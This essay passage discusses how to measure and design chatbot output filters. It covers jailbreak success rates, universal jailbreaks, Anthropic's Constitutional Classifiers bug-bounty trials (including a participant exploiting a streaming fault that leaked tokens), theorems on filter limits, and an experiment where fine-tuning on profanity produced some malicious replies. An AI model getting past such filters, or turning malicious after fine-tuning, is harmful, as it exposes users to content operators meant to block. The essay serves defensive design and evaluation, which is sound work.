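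In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. They liken this to comparing the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on an old one. The new drug would look better even if it worked no better than the old one. Likewise, a filter tested against single attempts will look better than an equally strong filter tested against the best of 100 attempts.

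A precise definition of failure can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

Tensor Trust shows how much the definition of success can matter. The game counted an attack as successful only if the model's whole reply was "access granted". Many replies began with those words and then continued. A person who didn't know the study's purpose reviewed a sample of these longer replies and judged that most did grant access. Counting the longer replies as successes would raise the success rate in Chen and colleagues' main sample from 5.6% to 9.5%.

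A claim that a filter is robust should therefore state at least:

- which version of the product the testers used, when, and with which filters switched on
- what counted as a failure, and who or what judged it
- how many people tried, who they were, and which languages they used
- how many attempts they made, how varied these were, and whether people could retry and share what worked
- how many attempts succeeded, how many people succeeded at least once, and an upper bound on the miss rate
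- how much acceptable text the filter blocked, and where that text came from

The furniture shop could report all of this in one paragraph. From 2 to 13 November 2026, 60 customers each made 100 varied attempts in English to get version 3 of its chatbot, with all filters on, to write a swear word in any recognisable spelling. They could retry but not share what worked. Two employees read the replies and found 12 failures in 6,000 attempts, a miss rate of 0.2%. If the attempts were independent, the true rate is probably no higher than about 0.35%. Nine of the 60 customers succeeded at least once. Over the same period, the filter wrongly blocked 18 of 4,000 replies in ordinary customer chats.

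By the formula, if 0.2% of attempts succeed, about 18% of people should succeed within 100 attempts. In these invented results, nine out of 60 people did, which is 15%. If the shop had said only that its filter "stops 99.8% of attacks", readers couldn't have worked out that about one determined customer in six gets a swear word.

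## What a swearing chatbot shows about stricter safeguards

If one determined customer in six can get the furniture shop's chatbot to swear, the shop may wonder whether its safeguards against serious misuse, such as helping somebody build a weapon, are also weak. How much the shop can infer from the swearing depends on how much the two kinds of protection have in common.

### What the protections share

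A model that says "damn" when playing a pirate must still refuse to explain how to make nerve gas. Training is part of what keeps it from doing either. A trick that weakens the model's general tendency to refuse, rather than its tendency to refuse one subject, could therefore work on both.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a chatbot's safeguards on many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and that these worked across a range of harmful subjects.

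Training a model to refuse can also be weak protection on its own, even against high-stakes requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around refusals. Without any filters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% of them.

Filters can share weaknesses too. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) used the same small classifier to check prompts and then the replies to them. Llama Guard let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts and between 59% and 67% of the replies to those prompts. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the prompts and between 83% and 90% of the replies. Some of the replies may have been harmless, so these results probably overstate how often both checks missed something dangerous. They still suggest that a second check by the same classifier adds less protection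 than an operator might expect.

### Why swearing may reveal very little

A chatbot that swears is often working as intended. When it says "damn" while playing a pirate, it is following a default that OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lets users adjust. This is no evidence about the rules that users and operators can't lift, a small set mostly about catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaking the law.

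Companies also put much more work into preventing severe harms. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that UK AI Security Institute testers broke in about five hours on biological misuse but in about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Davies says this difference is why a company's safety report can make a new model look robust just before people post toxic output from it.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap between two systems released six months apart. Its experts got past the older system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes with a publicly known method, but the newer system took them more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. More capable models were only slightly harder to break. In one comparison, scores on a science test accounted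 for about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Some strict filters don't check for swearing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, cite an OpenAI system whose first stage determines only whether text is related to biology, so a request to say "damn" would not be passed on for further checks. Anthropic's strictest protections, introduced with Claude Opus 4, targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company said they were not meant to address other issues.

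Weapons may also be an easier subject to filter. Few people need detailed instructions for making nerve gas, so a company can block those instructions without annoying many customers. Swearing has far more innocent uses, including fiction and quotation.

A clip of a chatbot swearing is therefore strong evidence of weak safeguards only if well-protected chatbots rarely swear. Suppose half of all chatbots have weak safeguards against dangerous requests, and users can get 90% of those to swear. The table shows how the strength of this evidence changes with the share of well-protected chatbots that users can also get to swear.

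| Well-protected chatbots that users can get to swear | Chance of weak safeguards if users get it to swear | Chance of weak safeguards if they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% |

In the first row, the clip raises a 50% guess to only 53% (0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8)). This row is probably the most realistic for general assistants, since some makers let users turn swearing on.

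### Filters built for weapons questions

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show what a company can build when it takes one kind of failure very seriously. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained.

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is forbidden. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
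2. A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote requests covering the whole list, along with harmless and harmful answers.
3. The researchers varied these texts by translating them, rewording them and imitating known jailbreaks.
4. They trained the classifiers on the results and on a separate collection of harmless text, which was there to reduce false alarms.

The constitution makes the filters easier to update. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

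One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the reply as the model writes it. After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

Anthropic first tested a prototype privately. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that produced detailed answers to all ten, and nobody got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than six. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

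One participant seemed to have succeeded, until the researchers found that a fault in the software around the classifier had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. A similar fault could affect a profanity filter, so a swearing chatbot might be the first visible sign of a problem that also affects stricter filters.

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had made a universal jailbreak the goal, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. Their standard makes sense for that danger, but it is much looser than the usual standard for swearing, where a single swear word counts as a failure. A safeguard could let through several partial answers about weapons and still pass the test.

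#### The public trial

Anthropic then improved the system and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count may leave out people who didn't pass it.

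Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas somebody making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it would normally be able to investigate repeat offenders and update them. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

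#### What the protection costs

In a separate automated test, the improved classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%.

The 2026 successor cuts that to about 1%. It first runs a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while processing the conversation. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. The system then combines the two scores. The probe can be set to flag exchanges on weak evidence because a flagged exchange gets a second check instead of a refusal.

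Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| Design | Added computation (oldest design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate checks on request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
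| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The safeguards became much cheaper to run, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and if discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different models, and the prizes and questions changed between tests.

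The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to the new rate of 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in roughly 1,700 hours of testing. Experts outside the prize programme found some for the third design in the table, using automated tools and much effort. That is a reason for caution about the final design, which fewer people had tested when the paper appeared.

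The classifiers check only for information about weapons, so they would not stop Claude from saying "damn". Getting Claude to swear therefore shows nothing about how well they work.

### What the theorems rule out

The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader than the mathematics supports. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, show that no filter can decide for every possible computer program whether its behaviour is permitted, a result that strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory. For replies of limited length, they prove that a filter judging meaning must either allow or block everything, provided that the model can disguise its answers in any reversible way and the filter can't know which disguises the user can undo. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility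 of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof assumes that there are puzzles nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. They prove a similar result for replies whose harm is hard to recognise. Like the proof in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, these results mean that no filter can be guaranteed to work, but filters can still be useful. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, as it is with an undisguised "damn". Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where access controls and monitoring of users can reduce risks that nobody can eliminate.

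### Training a model to swear

Inside the model, swearing might also be connected to worse behaviour. Researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could make it express malicious views in unrelated conversations. In an informal 2025 experiment, one researcher tested whether training on profanity would do the same.

The researcher asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download and modify, to describe subjects taken from Wikipedia titles. The researcher then had another model rewrite the answers with frequent swearing, telling it to keep the facts and the helpful content. Two models checked the rewritten answers and rejected any that seemed hostile or otherwise objectionable, which left about 2,000. The researcher then trained one copy of Llama further on the original answers and another on the sweary ones, a process called fine-tuning. Both copies answered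 open-ended questions, including what they would wish for.

The second copy swore heavily, and its answers became less coherent. It also picked up behavior that the examples weren't meant to teach. When a user said they were bored, it insulted them and demanded to know what was boring. Other answers were selfish or proposed radical policies, such as a global minimum wage.

A language model rated how well each answer fitted human values, but it marked down harmless answers for swearing. The researcher switched to another judge and told it that profanity was acceptable, which reduced the bias without removing it. The researcher then read the 75 lowest-rated answers and found that 10 were clearly malicious and 2 were merely selfish. The copy trained on polite answers had produced no malicious ones. The researcher mainly concluded that the sweary copy answered like the sort of person who swears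 a lot.

This is weak evidence that profanity makes a model dangerous. The experiment used one small model, and the person who designed it did most of the judging, with relatives checking ten of the decisions. The 10 malicious answers came from the 75 worst-rated ones, so 10 out of 75 is not the overall rate. The loss of coherence may explain some strange replies, and the rewritten examples may have contained hostility that the checks missed. The researcher examined the model's attitudes but did not test whether it had become more willing to give dangerous instructions.

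Persuading a chatbot to swear changes only the text it is working from, so the next customer gets the same model. Fine-tuning changes the model itself and can affect every later conversation with that copy. A game studio that fine-tunes a model to play a foul-mouthed pirate should therefore check whether the training has also made its replies cruel.

Before the experiment, the researcher had also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 didn't swear when only told to imitate a sailor or a drill sergeant. Direct requests for swearing worked better. Even a model that is allowed to swear in character may tend to avoid it, and a user can overcome that tendency without changing anything else about the model.

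### Evidence that could settle the question

To find out whether swearing predicts more serious failures, testers would have to try to cause both in the same chatbots. The chatbots should be clearly instructed not to swear, since otherwise the test would count permitted swearing as a failure.

| Test | If the weakness is shared | If the protections are separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank chatbots by how easily they swear and how easily they give dangerous help | The rankings are similar | The rankings have little in common |
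| Try the methods that produced swearing on dangerous requests | Many still work | Few still work |
| Fix the swearing, then repeat the dangerous requests | Fewer succeed | About as many succeed |
| Turn off the filters for dangerous content | Little changes | Dangerous requests succeed more often, but swearing doesn't |

Testers would need the companies' permission and a safe way to handle any dangerous answers. They should also vary their methods, because politely asking for a "damn" tests much less than overriding an explicit ban.

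The evidence so far suggests that weapons questions have separate protections at companies that have built special filters for them. The gap between five hours and ten minutes for the same model is hard to explain otherwise, and Anthropic's classifiers stopped most of the prompts that had got past the model without them. But these tests didn't measure swearing, and the UK AI Security Institute's results are now a year old.

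The inference is more plausible for subjects without a dedicated filter, where the chatbot relies mainly on the same training that failed to stop the swearing. If the furniture shop's chatbot swears despite a clear ban, the shop has good reason to check whether customers can also get it to insult people or write hate speech, but much less reason to assume it would explain how to make nerve gas.

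## Designing the check on what the chatbot says

An operator has to decide what it is guarding against before it chooses a filter. If the furniture shop guarded against "damn" as carefully as Anthropic guards against weapons questions, it would spend more money and block more good answers than preventing a mild swear word justifies.

### Start with the rule

For each kind of content, the operator can set a default that users may change, a rule that only the operator may change, or a fixed limit that applies in every conversation. The choice depends on the audience as well as the content. A writing assistant for adults could let users change the setting for "damn", while in the shop only the operator could change it. Both might bar the chatbot from using slurs in its own voice in every conversation.

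A written rule also settles later arguments about whether the chatbot was meant to behave as it did. OpenAI says it publishes its Model Spec partly to help people tell bugs from intended behavior. People who saw DPD's chatbot swear could only guess which rule it had broken.

The operator then has to decide how sure the filter should be before it blocks something. Let p be the chance that a reply breaks the rule. If the shop thinks one missed "damn" is as bad as four wrongly blocked answers, blocking is worthwhile when

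4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%.

If the shop thinks one missed slur is as bad as 99 wrongly blocked answers, it should block an answer when p, the probability that it contains a slur, is above 1%. A classifier's scores aren't always true probabilities, so the shop can't just use 0.2 and 0.01 as its thresholds, but it clearly needs a different threshold for each kind of word.

Ready-made filters may not match the operator's rules. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as categories of harmful content, but not swearing, so the shop could turn on all four filters and still need a word list. The default setting, which blocks text of medium severity, can also be wrong for a particular audience. *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026), a post on Microsoft's help forum, reports that the violence filter was stopping a forensic engineering firm's chatbot from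 describing forklift accidents in the firm's own case files. ElevenLabs, which supplied Darth Vader's voice in Fortnite, lets operators set the sensitivity of each category separately.

### Before, during or after display

The safest method is to check the whole reply before displaying any of it. The filter has the full context, and the user never sees a blocked reply. But a model that writes 60 tokens a second takes five seconds to write a 300-token reply, and the user looks at an empty screen during that time.

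Many chatbots stream their replies, which means they display the text while the model is still writing it. The filter checks the reply in pieces. The product can hold each piece until the filter has approved it, or show the piece immediately and stop the reply if the filter flags it.

A product that shows text before checking it can still withdraw it afterward, as ChatGPT did with "David Mayer". Removing the text helps if the customer had looked away, but not if a player is recording the screen. A half-written answer that vanishes also makes people curious.

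The product should delete withdrawn text from the conversation history as well as the screen. Otherwise one "damn" can still lead to another.

### How much escapes before a stop

Suppose the model writes 60 tokens a second, the filter checks after every 30 tokens, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. In the worst case, "damn" is the first token in a group of 30. The model finishes the group and then writes another 0.2 × 60 = 12 tokens while the check runs. If the product shows text immediately, the user can see

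30 + 12 = 42 tokens,

or roughly 30 words, before the reply stops. If "damn" is the last token in the group, the user sees only 13 tokens, counting the "damn" itself. The average is 27.5.

The product could instead hold back 42 tokens, which delays the reply by 42 ÷ 60 = 0.7 seconds. The user waits only once, at the start, because the filter then clears each group just as the screen finishes showing the one before.

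| Filter checks after | Time per check | Most tokens visible before a stop | Delay if the product holds text back | Checks in a 300-token reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every token | 0.01 s | 1 | 0.03 s | 300 |
| 10 tokens | 0.2 s | 22 | 0.4 s | 30 |
| 30 tokens | 0.2 s | 42 | 0.7 s | 10 |
| 200 tokens | 0.2 s | 212 | 3.5 s | 2 |
| The whole reply | 0.2 s | 300 | 5.2 s | 1 |

Smaller pieces reduce both the exposure and the delay, but they need more checks and give the filter less to read each time.

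A word list can do better than any row with a slow check, because comparing strings takes almost no time. If the longest entry is three words, the product needs to hold back only about three words, which is less than a tenth of a second of writing. Catching spaced-out spellings such as "d a m n" requires holding back a few more tokens. The shop could briefly hold back every reply for the word list and have a slower classifier check the text after it appears. It would never show a plainly spelled "damn", though an insult without swear words might appear for a moment.

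### What providers offer

Providers differ on whether to hold text back by default until it has been checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* and Microsoft's *Content streaming* describe services that do so unless the operator chooses otherwise. Once an operator turns on streaming checks, NVIDIA's free toolkit for adding filters, documented in *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, defaults to sending text before the check finishes. The voice products in ElevenLabs' *Guardrails* and OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* also let a reply begin before the check finishes.

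| Provider | Default | Alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Holds each piece until the check finishes | Shows text at once and blocks later pieces |
| Microsoft | Holds each piece until the check finishes | Shows text at once and signals a violation within about 1,000 characters |
| NVIDIA | Shows 200 tokens, then checks them | Checks each piece before showing it |
| ElevenLabs, custom rules | Starts the reply at once; often under 0.5 seconds of speech escapes | Waits for the check, which adds 0.2 to 0.5 seconds |
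| OpenAI, voice | Checks the transcript every 100 characters as it arrives | Checks once, when the transcript is complete |

Microsoft's 1,000 characters are about 250 tokens, which take about four seconds to write at 60 tokens a second. Many customer-service replies are shorter than that, so the customer could read the whole reply before the filter's signal arrives. Microsoft recommends the faster mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing, and advises operators who choose it to remove text that the filter flags late. For customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, it recommends holding text back until the filter has checked it.

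At 150 words a minute, half a second of speech is long enough for one word. One word getting through does little harm if a bank is trying to stop its chatbot from giving investment advice, but a check meant to block profanity is too late if that word is "damn".

Checking the reply in pieces can also split a word between two checks. If one piece ends with "da" and the next begins with "mn", a filter that reads them separately misses the word. NVIDIA deals with this by repeating the last 50 tokens of each piece at the start of the next check.

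### Judging half a reply

A classifier trained on complete replies can do badly on partial ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a classifier built on a 7-billion-parameter model. It wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read them whole, but 37% when it judged each reply again after every new token. A version trained on labels for individual words wrongly flagged only about 2% of harmless replies and caught 97% of harmful ones, on average after reading the first 18% of the text.

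Li and colleagues' system stops a reply after a set number of suspicious tokens. Raising that number increased the share of stops that were correct from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies caught from 99% to 91%. They suggest a low number for children and a higher one for customer service. Waiting for more than one suspicious token makes sense for harmful instructions, which take many words, but it is less useful for swearing, because the user sees the first swear word before the filter counts a second.

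Another approach is to estimate whether an unfinished reply will become harmful. A reply that begins "Your sofa is late because our driver is" breaks no rule yet, but an insult may follow. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for such cases. For each unfinished reply, they had four language models write four continuations each and scored all 16 for harm. The filter learned to predict the average score from the unfinished text.

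Of 813 unsafe replies, the largest version stopped 92.6% by the end of the sentence that human or machine labels marked as unsafe, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless replies that resembled unsafe ones. Decisions took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds across the timed filters, fast enough to check every token of a reply generated at 60 tokens a second.

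By this measure, a stop can count as on time even if the user has read nearly all of the offending sentence. This matters more for swearing than for instructions on making a weapon, because half a sentence can easily contain a swear word but is usually too little to help someone make a weapon. Prediction also works poorly for an isolated "damn", because a preceding word such as "Your" gives almost no hint that it is coming. For swearing, an operator would do better to hold back a few words and check them against a list.

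### Check what the user receives

A check is reliable only if it covers all the text the user sees. If a product checks a reply and then translates it, adds the customer's name or displays the model's working notes, some of the text on the screen has not been checked. The operator should put the check after the last step that changes the text.

With speech, that last step is the voice. The simplest arrangement, described in OpenAI's *Voice agents*, is to finish and approve the text before generating any audio. Some newer models produce speech directly, along with a transcript. OpenAI's voice toolkit checks that transcript, and OpenAI notes that it can often cut off a bad reply before the user hears it, because speaking takes longer than writing. A hundred characters take about seven seconds to say but less than half a second to write. The protection is weakest at the start of a reply, when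 the transcript is barely ahead of the voice.

Checking the transcript can still miss a sound-alike such as "Helen Back" ("hell and back"). The audio might also differ from the text. Google Cloud offers a check for such mismatches that can either delay the reply or run alongside it, but it wouldn't catch "Helen Back", because the voice reads the name correctly. A product that speaks needs a check that compares words by sound, and somebody should listen to a sample of the audio.

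### Layers, tests and patches

A second check helps most when it and the first check fail for different reasons, as a word list and a classifier usually do. ElevenLabs advises operators to put their most important rules in both the system prompt and a separate check, so the check can catch violations when the model drifts from its instructions.

The operator should rerun its tests after every update, including updates by suppliers. ElevenLabs still labels its checks an early version and warns that the defaults may change. Suppliers can also open a risky setting to more customers. Microsoft (2023) offered its faster streaming mode only to customers it had approved, but any customer can now choose it. A developer who wants quicker replies could turn it on without realising that the product no longer holds text back. The operator could detect this by making the model produce a listed word and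 checking what reaches the screen.

When somebody reports a bypass, the operator should test for the whole class of failure as well as the exact words. For "Helen Back", the work might go like this:

1. Save the exchange and note which version of the product produced it.
2. Describe the class: a name that sounds like an oath when the character says it.
3. Collect 20 more names of that kind and 20 innocent ones that resemble them, such as "Helen Baker".
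4. Give half of each set to the developers, and keep the other half to test their fix.
5. Add all 40, and the original, to the tests that run after every update.

If the fix works on the developers' names but fails on the others, it has only made the word list longer. Each test also needs repeating. If a request used to work one time in ten, 30 attempts in a row would still all fail 4% of the time (0.9^30) even if the fix did nothing.

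In the meantime, the operator can block the name "Helen Back". It should give the block an expiry date, by which the developers must replace it with a check that compares how words sound or explain why they haven't. Otherwise the blocklist fills up with forgotten entries, and one of them may eventually block something harmless, as a block on "virgin" would do to the name of the bank Virgin Money.

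### A dull refusal

Users can enjoy a dramatic refusal as much as a swear word, and Vader's scolding was part of the joke in his first clip. A refusal should therefore be short, nearly the same each time, and quick to return to the task. It shouldn't name the word or the filter, since an exact error message helps users work out which words are blocked. ElevenLabs records the details of a violation in the operator's logs and doesn't show them to the user.

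A vague reply may leave honest customers unsure what went wrong. The shop can mostly avoid this by answering the question anyway. If a customer asks where the damn sofa is and wants the answer in the same style, the chatbot can leave out the swearing and say, "It's in Leeds and should arrive on Friday."

When speech is flagged, ElevenLabs ends the call by default, but an operator that holds replies back can have the model try again up to three times, after the system removes the blocked reply from the conversation. Retell AI's *Guardrails*, which covers telephone agents, describes replacing the flagged speech with a safe placeholder so that the call continues. Ending a call over one "damn" seems excessive, particularly if the customer did nothing to cause it. Having the model try again is usually better, because the user gets an ordinary answer and may never notice the filter.

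Some users will keep trying to get past the check, and arguing with them would give them more material. ElevenLabs' *Safety framework for AI voice agents* suggests having the agent thank the caller and then transfer or end the call, "without debate or escalation".

### What the checks cost

Delay is the most obvious objection. Holding text back for 0.7 seconds is tolerable in a chat window, but in a game it adds to the wait for a model that may already be slow. The operator can hide some of the delay, for example by having a character turn towards the player before speaking. The operator can also run the slow checks only on content that justifies them.

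Extra checks cost money too. ElevenLabs sends every reply to another model for each custom rule, and each retry means writing and checking the reply again. Microsoft charges for the tokens a model wrote before the filter stopped it. An operator can save money by running a cheap check first, as Anthropic does with its probe, and sending only suspicious replies to a more expensive one.

More checks also mean more false alarms, and players may find the result bland if, for example, a villain can't threaten anybody. It helps to ban particular words and targets instead of a mood, and to count dullness as a failure in testing. If testers can't tell a pirate character's lines from a shop assistant's, the rules are too strict. Some blandness will remain, because a strict threshold for slurs will always remove some harmless lines.

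The privacy objection is harder to answer, because an operator needs records to find out what went wrong, but a teenager's chat with a game character may include a name, a school or a family argument. OpenAI's voice toolkit leaves audio out of its local history unless the developer chooses to include it. An operator could keep only flagged and reported exchanges, delete them after a month, and record only counts for everything else. It would then have no record of a reply that the check missed and nobody reported, and it couldn't investigate a sound-alike without keeping a little audio. I expect most parents of teenage users would prefer these gaps to fuller records.

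### A ghost pirate for players aged 13 and over

Suppose a studio is adding a talking character to an online game for players aged 13 and over. The character, Captain Marrow, is a bad-tempered pirate's ghost who joins a team of four. Everyone on the team hears him, so his rules have to suit the youngest player present, no matter who is talking to him.

| Content | Rule | Check | If the check flags a line |
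| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mocking a player's sailing | Default; any player on the team can turn it off | Instructions to the model | No block |
| "Damn" and anything stronger | Operator's rule; players can't change it | Word list and sound comparison | Rewrite once, then play a stock line |
| Slurs and hate | Fixed limit | Word list that ignores context, and a strict classifier | Play a stock line and save the exchange |
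| Sexual content, dangerous instructions, encouragement of self-harm | Fixed limit | The model maker's safeguards and a strict classifier | Play a stock line and save the exchange; for self-harm, also show where to get help |

Marrow swears with invented oaths such as "barnacles", which the studio's writers supply so that the model has something to say when a pirate would swear.

The game checks each line as follows:

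1. It turns the player's speech into text and replaces any listed word with a neutral marker, so Marrow has nothing to repeat.
2. The model writes one sentence. At 60 tokens a second, a sentence of 15 words, or about 20 tokens, takes 0.33 seconds.
3. The word list, sound comparison and classifier check it at the same time, which takes 0.2 seconds.
4. If it passes, the speech synthesiser reads it aloud and the same text appears as a subtitle.
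5. While Marrow is speaking, the model writes the next sentence and the filters check it.

Writing and checking the first sentence delays it by about half a second, not counting the synthesiser, and a rewrite would add another half second. Marrow then takes six seconds to say it, which leaves plenty of time to prepare the next. Checking every sentence before a talking character says it therefore adds almost no further delay. ElevenLabs warns that its own system can behave unpredictably when speech is held back and rewritten, so the studio would need to test this part thoroughly.

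Rewriting blocked sentences matters because even a low error rate affects many players. If the filters wrongly flag 0.5% of good sentences and a player hears 120 sentences in an evening, 45% of players will have at least one good sentence blocked. If a stock line plays only when the rewrite is also blocked, and the filters wrongly flag one rewrite in ten, only about 6% of players will hear a stock line in place of a good sentence.

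#### Tests and reports

Before launch, the studio tests ordinary play, harmless lines that come close to breaking a rule, and determined attempts to break one. Each test runs 30 times through the whole game, including the voice. The studio repeats these tests whenever it changes the model, instructions, word list or voice, and people listen to a sample of the results. Players in a closed trial also spend a month trying to make Marrow swear, because they will think of approaches the staff didn't.

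A button lets any player report Marrow's last line. It saves the text and ten seconds of his voice, but not the players' voices. Players who have made Marrow swear on purpose are unlikely to press it, so somebody at the studio also watches for clips online. A small in-game reward for the first report of each new kind of failure might persuade some of them to tell the studio before they share it online.

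#### Switching him off

The studio decides in advance what would make it switch Marrow off. If he says "damn", the developers patch the gap while he keeps talking. If he says a slur, the person on duty immediately switches him to 200 recorded lines until a fix passes its tests. He can still follow the team and shout about sharks, so the game keeps working for everyone.

The person on duty needs the authority to do this at two in the morning without asking a manager. The studio should practise the switch before launch and launch early in the week, unlike Epic, which released its Vader on a Friday.

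### Letting adults turn swearing on

The studio could also let adults turn on swearing. Players who only want to hear a pirate swear would then have no filter to get past. The setting would also make failures easier to identify, because any swearing while it was off would clearly break a rule. But no one seems to have measured how many attempts such a setting prevents. People who enjoy beating the filter itself would probably try to get whatever is still forbidden, which may be worse than mild swearing.

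The setting requires a way to identify adults. OpenAI found this difficult when planning an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which concerned erotic content rather than swearing. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* announced that ChatGPT would begin estimating which accounts belonged to people under 18. In March 2026, The Next Web reported that internal tests had found an error rate of about 10%, while Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* gave 12%.

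OpenAI postponed adult mode that month without setting a new date. In Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company had higher priorities but still believed in "treating adults like adults". According to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), the mode still had no launch date in September. OpenAI has used its age estimates to add restrictions. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the system judges to be under 18, automatically gets a version with stronger protections.

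Age estimates can be wrong in both directions. Suppose Marrow's game has a million players, 300,000 of them under 18, and the estimate is wrong for 10% of each group. Then 30,000 minors could turn on swearing, and 70,000 adults could not. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* notes that adults had complained that ChatGPT took them for minors, and that they could correct the error through Persona, an outside identity service.

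The Next Web considered a 10% error rate disastrous for explicit material. The same rate seems acceptable for "damn", since most teenagers hear worse at school. Asking every adult for a passport before a chatbot swears would collect far more sensitive information than mild swearing justifies. A stated age and a setting that is off by default would probably be enough for mild swearing, but slurs should stay forbidden at any age.

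In Marrow's game, one adult could also turn the setting on and make him swear at three teenage teammates. A clip of him swearing with permission would look like a failure, although a small on-screen label would help. The studio could reasonably offer the setting in solo play, with the label showing, and limit Marrow to "barnacles" whenever anyone else can hear him.
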